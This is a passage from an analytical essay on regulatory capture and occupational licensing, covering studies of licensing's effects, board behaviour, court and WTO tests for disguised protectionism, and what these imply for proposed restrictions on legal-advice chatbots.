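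To show that the lawyers changed the city's decision, we would need to know what the city would have done without them. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* points out that influence, unlike lobbying, cannot be observed. Influence is the difference between what officials did and what they would have done otherwise. Officials may also have agreed with the lawyers for their own reasons. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, notes that a rule can match an industry's wishes simply because the industry and the public want the same thing. An official reply to a lobbyist also proves little. Tran and colleagues cite an analysis of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

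Even outright corruption may not prove that an industry determined a policy. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, officials at the agency that oversaw offshore drilling took bribes and excessive gifts from the industry. But Christopher Carrigan, another contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, found a broad public consensus behind the agency's emphasis on energy production, so the agency might have put production first anyway.

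Hardly any case passes all three parts. Carpenter and Moss think the best candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to control entry into the US airline industry, but they say part of the proof has been hard to establish even there. Wallach calls their definition exceptionally demanding and notes that some of the book's contributors don't follow it.

The standard also misses some harmful rules by design, because it requires an industry to push policy away from the public interest *knowingly*. If lawyers have sincerely persuaded themselves that a ban protects tenants, their ban wouldn't count as capture however much harm it did. The experiments on self-serving bias suggest this gap is large. James Kwak's "cultural capture" fits the standard badly for a similar reason. Kwak argues that regulators come to identify with the people they regulate, defer to those with high status and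 avoid conflict with those they meet in person, none of which requires a plan by the industry.

Rules can also be bad because legislators were lazy or shortsighted, so a rule isn't justified just because nobody can prove capture. A city councillor who concludes that a ban would hurt tenants can vote against it without proving anything about lawyers' intentions.

### What motive predicts

Motive matters more once a rule is in force, because it helps predict what a group will do when someone has to interpret, enforce or amend the rule. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law regulating railroads. Olney wrote that the commission enforcing the law satisfied the public's demand for supervision, although the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that the commission would lean further toward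 the railroads' view as it aged. Scholars have often cited the letter as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss object that it shows only what one interested observer predicted, not what the commission later did. The letter is much better evidence of how the railroads' advisers hoped to use the commission.

New York's chatbot bill would also leave much open to dispute, including which answers count as "substantive". Lawyers' associations have a financial reason to argue for a broad reading, and will still have one when chatbots improve.

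How long a rule stays in force can decide whether it does more good than harm. Suppose the eviction chatbot gets one answer in a hundred wrong, each mistake costs a tenant $10,000, and lawyers make no mistakes. With 1,000 tenants a month, a ban prevents $100,000 of harm and costs tenants $56,000, a net gain of $44,000 a month. Three years later, a better chatbot gets only one answer in a thousand wrong. The ban now prevents only $10,000 of harm a month, leaving tenants $46,000 a month worse off. Tenants come out about $1.6 million ahead if the city repeals the ban then, but about $2.3 million behind if the lawyers keep it in force for another seven years.

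## What occupational licensing shows

Occupational licensing is probably the best-studied kind of rule that incumbents ask for in the name of safety. American states have licensed the same jobs at different times and with different strictness, so researchers can compare states to see why licensing laws passed and whether customers were better off afterwards.

### Why states license some jobs and not others

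Carollo and colleagues used the text of state laws to date the regulation of over 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. They also examined whether states license the more dangerous jobs, using software to score each occupation from a written description of its tasks, including descriptions published in 1939. This "criticality" score reflects how bad the consequences of a mistake are and how often workers make decisions for themselves. Asking workers about the danger could have been misleading, since people in licensed jobs may have learned to describe their work as risky.

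States were more likely to regulate riskier jobs. A criticality score one standard deviation higher raised the chance that a state regulated an occupation in 2020 by 7 percentage points. Complexity had the same effect, and contact with the public had a slightly larger one. States also tended to regulate riskier occupations earlier. Barbers and cosmetologists are the notable exception, since every state licenses them even though their work scores below average on both risk and complexity.

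At least by 2020, the type of rule also matched the risk and complexity of the work. States tended to license work that was both risky and complex, certify work that was complex but not risky, and register work that was risky but not complex.

Competition also mattered, though the evidence so far looks like government in the public interest. For the years before 1940, Carollo and colleagues estimated how many European immigrants would have entered each occupation in each state, based on where earlier migrants from the same country had settled and what jobs they did elsewhere. Occupations that faced more of this competition were more likely to be regulated. One extra predicted immigrant per native worker over five years, an enormous inflow, raised the conditional probability of regulation by 11 percent. Legislators could have been worried about the newcomers' training, but that wouldn't explain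 why many of the laws required US citizenship.

The founding of a professional association had a larger effect. Carollo and colleagues dated the founding of each state's association for nine occupations, including lawyers, nurses and accountants. Within five years of the founding, states were over 20 percentage points more likely to regulate the occupation, with no sign of an upward trend beforehand. Civil engineers, whose national society had opposed licensing, were an exception.

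It's less clear that a state without an association would have gone unregulated, because practitioners who wanted a law may have founded an association to get it. In 1906 the Maryland nurses' association described state registration as the main early work of all such societies. Either way, the laws followed when incumbents organised, presumably without any increase in the dangers of nursing at that time.

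Once in place, the rules tended to get stricter. States eventually replaced more than half of certification and registration laws with licensing, but permanently repealed less than 5 percent of the policies in the data. Many of those repeals came after the occupation had practically disappeared, as with horseshoers and watchmakers. This persistence is one reason some states review licensing bills before passing them. The tendency to move to licensing may have weakened, though. Before 1940, a state that already registered an occupation was much more likely to license it later, but this was no longer true after 1980.

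### Why a useful licence tends to become too strict

In an anecdote from 1952, which Carollo and colleagues warn may be apocryphal, representatives of a trade ask a governor to license it. The governor asks whether they care about public safety or want a monopoly, and their spokesman replies that they want "a little of each". Carollo and colleagues built a mathematical model in which this answer is about right.

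In the model, a politician decides how much training to require. The politician cares about the public's welfare but also wants contributions from a professional association. Required training discourages people from entering the occupation, which raises pay by making workers scarcer. If the training improves the work, it also raises pay by making customers willing to spend more.

Suppose a state is deciding how many months of training to require of electricians. To use invented figures, each month costs a typical newcomer the equivalent of 4 percent of pay, but costs association members only 1 percent because licensing laws usually exempt existing workers from some requirements. If customers and workers respond equally strongly to pay, the model implies that pay rises by the average of the training's value to customers and its cost to newcomers.

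| Month of training | Extra that customers would pay | Cost to a newcomer | Rise in pay | Members' net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10% | 4% | 7% | 6% |
| Second | 6% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| Third | 2% | 4% | 3% | 2% |
| Fourth | 0% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

The first two months are worth more than they cost, so a politician who cared only about the public would require two. But members gain from all four months, because even the fourth, which customers don't value at all, keeps people out. A politician who wants the association's support therefore has a reason to require more than two. The four-month licence is still better than none, since customers value the training at 18 percent in total and it costs 16 percent. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this would be weak capture, and the remedy is to cut the requirement to two months.

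The model also gives another explanation for the finding that states license riskier work. An association's members gain most from a month of required training when customers value that training most, so the association has the strongest reason to lobby where the case for training is good. Riskier occupations would therefore get licences first even if politicians cared only about contributions.

Carollo and colleagues' model predicts that states will regulate too much if incumbents find the requirement easier to meet than newcomers do, and too little if they find it harder. They think under-regulation is less common in practice, and they see the spread of licensing to less risky work and the rarity of repeal as signs of excess. However, most of the evidence that practitioners drive licensing comes from the early laws. Since 1980, the party in power has predicted new regulation better than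 the size of the occupation has, and the federal government has effectively required states to license several occupations, including truck drivers and nursing assistants.

### What licences do to pay and quality

*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) found that licensed workers across 44 countries earn roughly 6 to 19 percent more than comparable unlicensed workers. This could be because licences create rents, but it could also be because licensed workers are better at their jobs or need compensation for years of training.

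Kleiner and Soltas (2019), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, tried to separate these explanations by comparing occupations that some states license more than others. Employment should rise if licensing mainly improves the service, because customers would want more of it, and fall if licensing mainly keeps people out. They found that licensing raised wages and hours but reduced employment. They estimated that it reduced the total value workers and consumers get from an occupation by an average of 12 percent. Workers bore about 70 percent of that loss, because higher pay didn't make up for the time and money they spent qualifying. Workers who already had a licence when the rule came in would have done much better than average.

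This estimate covers occupations that some states license and others don't, where the case for a licence is likely to be weakest. It doesn't apply to surgeons, whom every state licenses. According to Carollo and colleagues, Kleiner and Soltas also found that licensing had better effects in the occupations that many states license.

The clearest evidence that a licence can save lives comes from midwives. States and some cities began requiring midwives to be licensed at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used those differences in timing to estimate that the requirement reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7 percent. Midwifery is close to the ideal case for licensing, because a midwife's mistakes could kill and a woman in labour could not judge the midwife's skill.

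Other studies of health care found higher prices without better results. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) used the dental records of US Air Force recruits to compare states with strict and lenient licensing of dentists. Stricter licensing raised the price of basic dental care but didn't lead to healthier teeth. *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements* (Kleiner, Marier and colleagues, 2016) examined legal limits on what nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) may do without a doctor. Tighter limits raised the price of a child's routine check-up by 3 to 16 percent. The researchers found no effect on infant mortality or malpractice insurance costs, though both are crude measures of the quality of a check-up.

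Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2024), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, studied a large website where people hire plumbers, painters and other home-improvement workers. The site shows whether it has verified a worker's licence, but customers' choices depended much more on reviews. Where licensing rules were stricter, jobs drew less competition and prices were higher, but customers didn't give better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again.

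Hall, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Licensing of Uber Drivers*, had better evidence than ratings alone, because Uber also records how its drivers drive. Uber tends to send the nearest car, so it's close to random whether a passenger gets a licensed driver. Hall and colleagues compared trips around the border between New York City and New Jersey, and trips in Houston before and after the city relaxed its rules. They found no consistent evidence that licensing helped passengers. The drivers who joined in Houston after the change differed markedly from the licensed ones in age and experience, but not in their ratings or their driving.

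The evidence on licensing and quality is more mixed than reviews tend to suggest. Miron (2026), in *Freeing Workers to Work*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, says that existing evidence doesn't support the claim that licensing keeps out low-quality providers, but the midwives are a counterexample. Even *Appendix C*, a table of earlier research from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that campaigns against licensing, lists results on both sides. One study of real estate brokers found that licensing improved the record on consumer complaints, while a study of teachers in New York City found that certification had no effect on pupils' test scores.

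Ratings are also a poor measure of the harms that licensing is supposed to prevent. A homeowner can give an electrician five stars for being prompt and polite, and never learn that the wiring is dangerous. *The Industry Costs and Benefits of Occupational Licensing* (Plemmons, Deyo and Rhine, 2026) found that licensing requirements were generally not associated with better consumer ratings, and were sometimes associated with worse ones. This is some evidence about services that customers can judge for themselves, such as haircuts, but much less about the safety of wiring.

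Still, the studies conflict less than they first appear to. The midwifery laws set a minimum standard for dangerous work that often had none before. The studies of dentists and nurse practitioners tested whether stricter rules helped when everyone already had to meet a fairly high standard. In the electricians' table, the midwifery laws correspond to the first month of training, and the stricter rules for dentists and nurse practitioners correspond to the fourth.

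### Doctors, who face a cap as well as a test

Licensing exams keep out people who can't pass them, but American medicine also limits the number of training places, which keeps out some people who could pass.

*Physician Competition* (Gottlieb and Nicholson, 2026) reports that the US population over 64 grew by 140 percent between 1980 and 2025, while first-year places at traditional medical schools grew by only 34 percent. In 2025 there were 2.3 applicants per place. The United States has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.8 across the OECD's mostly rich member countries.

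After medical school, doctors must train as hospital residents for at least three years. A hospital that wants to train more residents in a specialty needs permission from a private committee made up mainly of doctors. In 2024 orthopedic surgeons earned $680,000 on average, while averages in primary care ranged from $265,000 to $326,000. More than a fifth of the US graduates who applied only for orthopedic surgery, dermatology or plastic surgery that year failed to get a place. Long training and hard work explain some of the difference in pay. But without a cap, pay that high should attract more orthopedic surgeons until pay falls.

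Incumbents and a bad forecast both contributed to the shortage of places. In 1981 a committee advising Congress predicted a surplus of 145,000 doctors by 2000 and recommended admitting fewer students. Congress stopped subsidising medical schools, and the number of graduates hardly changed until the mid-2000s. By then, the committee's successor was predicting a shortage. We can't tell from the number of doctors alone how much of the restriction was due to rent-seeking and how much to the forecast.

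The barriers around primary care have since weakened because other people can now do some of the work. Since 1984, 27 states have allowed nurse practitioners to diagnose patients, treat them and prescribe drugs without a doctor's supervision. Nurse practitioners earn less than half as much as primary care doctors. The Association of American Medical Colleges has been predicting a shortage of doctors since at least 2006, but the average wait to see a family doctor was about 20 days in both 2009 and 2022. After allowing for training and working hours, primary care doctors earn slightly less than lawyers, so they may collect no rent, at least relative to another licensed profession. Doctors in other specialties still earn substantially more.

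Gottlieb and Nicholson's explanation for the change is similar to Stigler's account of veterinarians, who got licences later where their customers were organised. Patients used to deal with doctors individually. Today the three largest private health insurers cover 122 million people, and state governments spend more on health care for the poor than on anything except schools. Insurers and states both have good reason to want cheaper substitutes for doctors, and Gottlieb and Nicholson include "emerging artificial intelligence tools" among these substitutes.

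### How licensing boards treat outsiders and members

States usually leave the details and enforcement of a licensing law to a board whose members mostly work in the occupation. Rebecca Allensworth, a law professor at Vanderbilt University, attended dozens of board meetings in Tennessee for her book *The Licensing Racket* (2025). She described the meetings in a Hoover Institution interview, *The Licensing Racket, And How To Fix It* (2026).

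When Allensworth asked why the state licensed alarm installers, people in the trade told her about salespeople who frighten elderly couples into buying a second system. For auctioneers, the reason given was fraud, such as fake bids. But the boards tended to dismiss customers' complaints about these things as business disputes. They "would throw the book" at people accused of working without a licence, and those complaints usually came from licensed competitors. Allensworth read a year of disciplinary decisions and found that in some cases a board was 10 times more likely to act on unlicensed work than on the misconduct that supposedly justified the licence.

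That is the most extreme figure from one set of boards in one state. Some of the gap may also arise because some violations are harder to prove than others, since a board can check its own register in a minute but may never find out what a salesperson told a customer. Still, a board that cared mostly about fraud would presumably put some effort into the harder cases.

Boards for the more prestigious professions were lenient with their own members, which shocked Allensworth. Some doctors who had supplied patients with drugs in exchange for sex got a second chance, and she saw third and fourth chances too. This counts against the view that boards simply maximise income, because expelling a doctor removes a competitor. Allensworth thinks board members identify with the person in front of them. Members also argued that expelling a doctor would waste $1.5 million of training and leave patients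 in the area without care. But the same boards were hostile to arguments about access to care when someone proposed letting more people into the profession.

Board members talked about public protection and cared a good deal about the standing of their profession, much as you'd expect from the experiments on self-serving bias. They didn't talk about incomes, and Allensworth thinks they didn't have incomes in mind either.

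Licensing boards kept raising their requirements for newcomers. In the 1990s, one board required drug and alcohol counsellors to complete about 1,500 hours of supervised work. It later doubled that to 3,000 hours, and then to 6,000. Boards could also stretch the definition of the occupation they licensed to cover a new product. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Allensworth described a programmer who sold schools and hospitals a system that recognised the faces of people banned from the premises. The alarm installers' board decided that he was installing alarms without a licence. He told the board that getting one would take months, and competitors overtook him in the meantime. Tennessee has since stopped licensing alarm installers.

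The best-known case of this kind involves teeth whitening in North Carolina. Dentists there had offered the service since the 1990s, and in about 2003 kiosks and salons began to offer it for less. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, where six of the eight members were practising dentists. Most of the complaints were about the low prices, and few mentioned harm to customers. From 2006 the board sent at least 47 letters ordering people to stop, and in many of them it warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime. It also wrote to shopping malls that rented space to the kiosks. The letters led the kiosks and salons to stop offering the service.

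The Federal Trade Commission charged the board with breaking competition law. The board replied that it was an arm of the state and therefore immune. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against the board, holding that a board controlled by people who compete in the market it regulates has immunity only if the state actively supervises it. The majority reasoned that professional ethics and a wish to limit competition can blend so that even the professionals find them hard to tell apart. The dissenting justices objected that a board created by a state legislature is a state agency, whoever sits on it, and that states had put practitioners on such boards for more than a century.

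The court did not decide whether teeth whitening should be allowed at kiosks. North Carolina could still have reserved the work for dentists if its legislature had clearly said so, or if officials who did not practice dentistry had reviewed the cease-and-desist letters. Lawyers also send such letters to people they accuse of the unauthorized practice of law.

Allensworth calls licensing boards "born captured", but she doesn't want to abolish every licence. She would keep licences for work that can't be reduced to instructions, such as diagnosing cancer or defending someone accused of murder, if customers can't judge the work or mistakes hurt people other than the customer. For tattoos, the state could write rules on cleaning needles and send inspectors, as it does with restaurants. Where licences remain, she would take decisions away from boards dominated by the profession. In Britain, at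 least half of the people who make decisions about regulating doctors are not doctors, and they are paid and trained for the job.

### What carries over to AI

Like the immigrants of 1900, chatbots threaten established workers with a sudden increase in competition. The licensing record suggests that organised professions will respond by asking for rules. But AI may also bring new kinds of mistakes, and people worried about those would ask for rules at the same time. So we can infer little about a bar association's motive from the fact that it began its campaign when chatbots became good enough to compete.

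The more useful lesson comes from Carollo and colleagues' model, in which rules become too strict because incumbents can comply more cheaply than newcomers. A rule that only a human may give legal advice is the extreme case, since every lawyer already complies and no chatbot can. Lawyers who use AI in their own work would lose out if the rule also covered that use, so they might ask for an exception for AI supervised by a lawyer.

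The comparison between licensing workers and restricting AI is weaker when it comes to training costs. Much of the loss that Kleiner and Soltas estimated falls on people who spend years qualifying. But if a state makes a chatbot pass an exam, the developer pays for it once and can spread the cost over every user. If the state bans the chatbot instead, the loss falls mainly on customers. A regulator also wouldn't have to worry about wasting $1.5 million of a person's training when it orders a faulty chatbot off the market.

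AI systems are also easier to test than people in some ways. A licensing exam samples what one person knows on one day, and the state then relies on the result for decades. An examiner can test a chatbot on thousands of eviction notices and retest it after every update. So the quality of software is less often too hard to observe directly, except on questions without an agreed answer.

The studies of licensing barely address mistakes that repeat. A bad midwife endangered only her own patients, but if a state changes its notice period and a popular chatbot misses the change, every tenant who asks gets the same wrong answer until someone notices. Among 40 lawyers, a few might miss the change, but probably not all. A chatbot could get fewer answers wrong than the lawyers over a year and still do more damage in one bad week. But its operator can correct the mistake for everyone at once, which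 is impossible with 40 lawyers. Which effect is larger depends on how quickly the operator discovers the mistake, which an ordinary licensing exam doesn't measure.

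## How courts, trade tribunals and legislatures test for disguised protection

Courts and trade tribunals often have to decide whether a rule that a government defends as a safety measure really exists to protect local sellers. They mostly compare the rule with the danger it is supposed to prevent, and ask whether there was a less restrictive alternative, meaning a measure that would prevent the same harm while excluding fewer suppliers. They rarely try to determine what legislators privately intended.

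### Shochu and salmon

Japan taxed shochu, a spirit made almost entirely in Japan, at much lower rates than whisky, gin and other spirits. The European Communities, Canada and the United States complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members may not use internal taxes to protect domestic producers. In 1996, the WTO Appellate Body ruled that a complainant must prove that the imported and domestic products compete, that the tax on the imports is more than trivially higher, and that the difference protects domestic production. The last point is "not an issue of intent", and a tribunal can usually judge it from "the design, the architecture, and the revealing structure" of the measure. Foreign distillers could have made shochu to get the lower tax, but high import duties made it hard for them to sell it in Japan.

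This approach works even if the legislators meant no harm to foreigners. But it can't settle a dispute about safety by itself, because a justified ban on dangerous imports also helps domestic producers. The WTO has a separate agreement on measures that protect human, animal and plant health. According to teaching material from the Jean Monnet Program (2025), an unnecessary health restriction can be an especially deceptive trade barrier because its technical complexity makes it hard to challenge.

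In 1975 Australia banned imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon to keep out fish diseases. Canada challenged the ban, and in 1998 the WTO Appellate Body agreed with a lower panel that it was a disguised restriction on trade. The ruling relied on several facts taken together:

- Australia admitted herring for use as bait and live ornamental fish, which appeared to carry at least as high a risk as the ocean-caught Pacific salmon it banned.
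- The difference in treatment was large, since one product faced a total ban and the others could come in.
- Australia had no proper risk assessment. Its 1996 report discussed what might happen but did not properly evaluate how likely it was.
- A 1995 draft had recommended admitting the salmon under certain conditions. The final report reversed this without explaining why.
- Australia may not have controlled the movement of its own salmon as strictly, though the Appellate Body gave this little weight.

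The panel had also counted "discrimination" between salmon and the other fish as a separate factor, but the Appellate Body removed it because it only restated the first point.

Australia was free to be cautious, because a government may choose its own level of protection, even zero risk. But it can't insist on very low risk from salmon and then ignore the same risk from bait. An alternative counts against a ban only if it is reasonably available, achieves the government's chosen level of protection, and restricts trade significantly less. The panel found that Australia had such an alternative, but the Appellate Body overturned that finding because the panel had compared the options with a requirement to heat-treat salmon instead of the ban itself. Australia later wrote new import rules, and another panel rejected most of Canada's objections to them.

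### Maine's baitfish

Robert Taylor, a bait dealer in Maine, ordered 158,000 live minnows from outside the state, although Maine banned imports of live baitfish. He argued that the ban violated the constitutional limits on states' power to obstruct interstate trade. Under the test in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Maine v. Taylor* (1986), a state that discriminates against outside goods must show that its law serves a legitimate local purpose and that no available, nondiscriminatory measure would serve that purpose as well.

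Maine won 8–1. Scientists testified that baitfish from other states carried parasites uncommon in Maine's wild fish, and that shipments might include other species that could upset the ecology of its lakes. Like Australia, Maine admitted some other fish, but it could explain why: inspectors could certify a shipment of salmon or trout by examining a sample, while nobody had developed such a procedure for baitfish. Taylor said that experts could easily develop one. The court replied that a state need not develop "new and unproven means of protection at an uncertain cost", though the ban might become hard to justify once a procedure existed.

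There was also some evidence of a protectionist motive. In 1981 Maine's wildlife department asked why "we should spend our money in Arkansas" when the state could produce its own bait. The court gave the remark little weight because it came from three sentences in a 2,000-word statement, written 22 years after the ban became law.

Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, noting that Maine was the only state with a flat ban and had a flourishing bait industry of its own. He thought ambiguity about the dangers and the alternatives should defeat a discriminatory rule. The majority thought a state shouldn't have to wait for scientists to agree while potentially irreversible damage occurred.

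### Two rulings on caskets

Most licensing laws treat local and outside applicants alike, so US courts usually apply a much weaker test, rational-basis review, which requires only that the law be rationally related to a legitimate aim. Larkin's *Public Choice Theory and Occupational Licensing* traces this leniency to the New Deal of the 1930s. Since then, the Supreme Court has been reluctant to second-guess legislatures' economic choices.

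Oklahoma generally allowed only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets within the state to families who had just lost someone. To get the licence, an online casket seller would have needed 60 college credit hours and a year's apprenticeship that included embalming 25 bodies. Less than 5 percent of the required training concerned selling caskets. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the law anyway in *Powers v. Harris* (2004).

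The Tenth Circuit accepted that the requirement might be wasteful. But challengers had to disprove every conceivable justification, including any that the judges came up with themselves. The judges suggested protecting Oklahoma's funeral homes from competition, and held that this was a legitimate aim, which the law clearly served. They argued more persuasively for deferring to legislatures, on the grounds that states could hardly function if courts kept telling them to "try again" and that judges have no objective standard of the public good to measure economic laws against. One of the three judges agreed with the result but would not endorse protectionism as an aim.

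Louisiana had a similar law. The monks of Saint Joseph Abbey sold plain wooden caskets for $1,500 and $2,000, much less than funeral homes charged. The state's funeral board, where funeral directors and embalmers held eight of the nine seats, ordered them to stop. To comply with the law, the monks would have had to build embalming facilities and a parlour for 30 people, and employ a full-time funeral director.

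The monks won in the Fifth Circuit's *St. Joseph Abbey, et al v. Paul Castille, et al* (2013). The judges held that a state may favour an industry if doing so serves the public in some way, but that "mere economic protection" is not a legitimate aim. They still let the state justify the restriction after the fact, but checked its justifications against the rest of Louisiana's law. The board claimed that the restriction protected public health and stopped people from buying unsuitable caskets. Yet Louisiana set no standards for caskets, did not require anyone to be buried in one, and let residents buy them from other states. The training it required for funeral directors did not cover caskets, and deceptive sales were already illegal.

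The two rulings bind courts in different states. Even the Fifth Circuit's test catches only rules whose safety rationale collapses on inspection. It probably wouldn't catch a ban on eviction chatbots, because chatbots do sometimes get deadlines wrong. (Challenges based on free speech, such as *Upsolve v. James*, can demand more of a state.)

Klein (2022), in *Occupational Licensing*, argues that courts can strike down only the most egregious licensing laws, but that lawsuits can push legislatures to act. Missouri required African-style hair braiders to complete at least 1,000 hours of training that taught them nothing about braiding. A federal appeals court upheld the requirement in 2018 despite its "imperfect" fit with public health. The legislature replaced the requirement that same year with a $20 registration fee, a training video and inspections.

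### Evidence before the rule exists

Before creating a licence, some American states conduct a sunrise review, in which a state agency assesses a proposal to regulate an occupation. The agency examines what harm the unregulated work does and often considers milder options such as inspections or compulsory insurance. Most sunrise laws put the burden of proof on the people who want the regulation. *Too Many Licenses* (Sanchez, Pohl and Knepper, 2022) covers 494 reviews that 15 states carried out between 1985 and 2017. Professional associations initiated at least 83 percent of them, and consumer advocates 4 percent.

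About 80 percent of the reviews did not recommend a licence, and 54 percent recommended no new regulation. In some of the others, reviewers proposed a narrower remedy. The Institute for Justice's *Is Licensing a Good Idea* mentions a Colorado proposal to require a bond from closing agents, who handle the final paperwork of property sales.

When reviewers did not recommend a licence, legislatures accepted that conclusion 65 percent of the time. Legislatures also enacted 84 licences that reviewers had not recommended, on average eight years after the review. Professional associations can wait for a friendlier legislature, and some occupations sought a licence as many as five times in the same state.

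The Institute for Justice, which published the study, is not neutral. It represented the casket sellers who lost in the Tenth Circuit, according to its *Oklahoma Caskets*. But the recommendations it counted came from state agencies, whose reports are public. A bigger problem is that the outcome of a review seems to depend heavily on who does it. Colorado's reviewers recommended new licences in 8 percent of reviews and Arizona's in 61 percent. Arizona reviewed only health occupations, but this explains little of the gap, because reviewers across all the states recommended licences in just a quarter of health reviews. The study also doesn't compare these states with ones that lack sunrise reviews, so we can't tell how many licences the reviews prevented.

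In 2013 Georgia's reviewers advised against licensing lactation consultants, who help mothers breastfeed. The association that lobbied for the licence had told its members that its advocacy would help each of them have "a more prosperous career". In 2016 Georgia enacted a licence that would have put more than 800 consultants with a different certification out of work. A lawsuit kept it from taking effect, and the state's supreme court struck it down in 2023.

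The European Union made a comparable test compulsory in 2018. Its directive requires member states to check that any new restriction on a profession is proportionate, meaning that it suits a genuine public aim and goes no further than necessary. Purely economic aims don't qualify. If bad work would hurt only the customer, the government must consider less restrictive measures than reserving the work for the profession. The assessment must be objective and independent, but the government proposing the restriction is responsible for arranging it.

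### Who loses when the evidence runs out

These tests differ most in who has to prove what, and so in the mistakes they are likely to make.

| Test | Who bears the burden | What they must show | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's alcohol tax | Complaining country | The tax favours competing domestic products | Says little about safety benefits |
| Australia's salmon ban | Complaining country, but the government needs a risk assessment | Similar risks get unequal treatment, or a milder measure would do | Rejects a sound rule with a poor assessment |
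| Maine's baitfish ban | The state | A real purpose and no available alternative | Keeps a ban because nobody has developed the alternative |
| Oklahoma's caskets | Challenger | No conceivable justification | Upholds almost any protectionist rule |
| Louisiana's caskets | Challenger | Every justification fails on the facts | Upholds a bad rule with a plausible rationale |
| Sunrise review | Usually whoever wants the licence | Harm that milder measures can't prevent | Rejects a rule against a harm with no track record |
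| EU directive | The government | A public aim and no milder way to achieve it | Accepts a government's assessment of its own proposal |

When nobody knows how large the danger is, the outcome of a case depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the city in the eviction example can't tell whether its chatbot gets one answer in a hundred wrong or one in a thousand. On the figures used earlier, striking down the ban costs tenants $44,000 a month if the error rate is one in a hundred, and keeping it costs them $46,000 a month if the rate is one in a thousand. If the two rates are equally likely, the expected losses are nearly equal, so it hardly matters who bears the burden. Finding out the true rate would be worth about $22,000 a month, so the city should test the chatbot.

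Maine could have lifted its ban at any time, but it might never have got rid of an established parasite. When lifting a rule by mistake could do permanent harm, there is good reason to let it stand while someone investigates, provided that the investigation takes place.

Some people object that judges and trade panels shouldn't weigh uncertain and unprecedented risks at all. The magistrate in Maine heard four scientists disagree about parasites that were already known to science. With a new kind of danger, experts may have little to testify about, and a sunrise review that looks for past victims won't find any. If an official wrongly allows something catastrophic, an appeal can't undo the harm.

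These tests mostly don't require a tribunal to measure the risk. In the salmon case, the Appellate Body asked whether Australia had evaluated the likelihood of disease and whether it treated similar risks alike. It would have accepted an evaluation in words instead of numbers, and it set no minimum level of danger. The health agreement also lets governments act provisionally when the science is insufficient, as long as they seek better evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. Trade tribunals don't reject every contested health rule. Third World Network reported that in 2020 the Appellate Body ruled against Honduras and the Dominican Republic in their challenge to Australia's plain packaging for tobacco. This was the Appellate Body's last ruling for the time being, because the United States was blocking appointments to its vacant seats.

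I think this reply works for familiar dangers but is weaker for unprecedented ones. The Appellate Body could compare salmon with herring because both might carry the same disease. If a danger resembles nothing else, somebody has to choose what to compare it with, and that choice may decide the case. Less restrictive alternatives are also harder to find, because a new danger may not have a reliable test yet. In the Maine case, one expert said that the procedures for salmon and trout had taken years of heavily financed research. The court left bait dealers to pay for similar research on baitfish, and Maine's own bait industry stood to gain if they didn't.

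## Observable features that separate protection from rent extraction

Courts and trade tribunals usually judge a rule only after somebody challenges it. But they rely mostly on public facts, so anyone can ask similar questions about an AI bill before it becomes law:

1. Does the rule set a performance standard or a provider restriction?
2. Can an AI product qualify by passing a test?
3. Do human providers have to meet the same error standard?
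4. Are incumbents exempt?
5. Does the rule's scope follow the severity of the harm?
6. Did anyone try, or at least consider, less restrictive alternatives?
7. Do the backers compare AI with the help people would really get, which is often none?
8. Who enforces the rule, and who complains?
9. Where does the money go?
10. Do the backers change their position when the evidence changes?

A question helps tell protective rules from rent-creating ones only if its answer tends to differ between them. For every question, the obvious reading of the answer is sometimes wrong.

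### What a supplier has to do to qualify

A limit on how often advisers get deadlines wrong protects tenants whoever advises them. A restriction on who may give advice also keeps out chatbots that would meet that limit, and excluding those chatbots helps only the lawyers. Markovich (2026) similarly argues in *From UPL to consumer protection, a framework for tech-enabled legal services* that regulators should judge legal software by whether it misleads or harms its users, not by whether it "practices law". Markovich also has an interest in these rules, as head of the Justice Technology Association, a trade group for companies that make such software. But even Markovich would keep the restriction on who may represent other people in court. A judge needs someone to hold responsible for what is said there, and a performance standard doesn't provide that.

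People who back a restriction because they worry about bad legal advice should be willing to accept a test that admits chatbots that give good advice. Lawyers who worry about their incomes lose at least as much business to a good chatbot as to a bad one. A rule with a real route to approval is therefore hard to explain as rent-seeking by lawyers, unless the test is so expensive or strict that nobody can pass it. The lack of a test is weaker evidence of rent-seeking than it looks, because a ban can be right when the danger is serious and no test for it exists. A pass also doesn't show much if developers trained the product on the kind of question the exam contains.

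If a 1% error rate is too high for a chatbot, it is presumably too high for a lawyer. A profession that demands a strict error limit for machines but has never measured its own error rate is probably concerned about something besides errors. GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, similarly argues that the pursuit of a perfect safety record shouldn't keep out driverless cars that already drive more safely than people.

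Holding machines and people to the same standard can be wrong when many machines can fail at once. In December 2025, many of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled during a power cut and clogged the streets of San Francisco. The Amalgamated Transit Union mentions the incident in its list of legislative demands, *Protecting the Public in a Developing Autonomous Vehicle Landscape* (2026). A regulator could reasonably set a stricter limit on such mass failures for software that drives thousands of cars.

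### Whom and what the rule covers

A dangerous activity is usually dangerous when incumbents do it too. Exempting incumbents lets them avoid a cost that their rivals have to pay, as Mattel did with its own laboratories and the owners of old coal plants did under the Clean Air Act.

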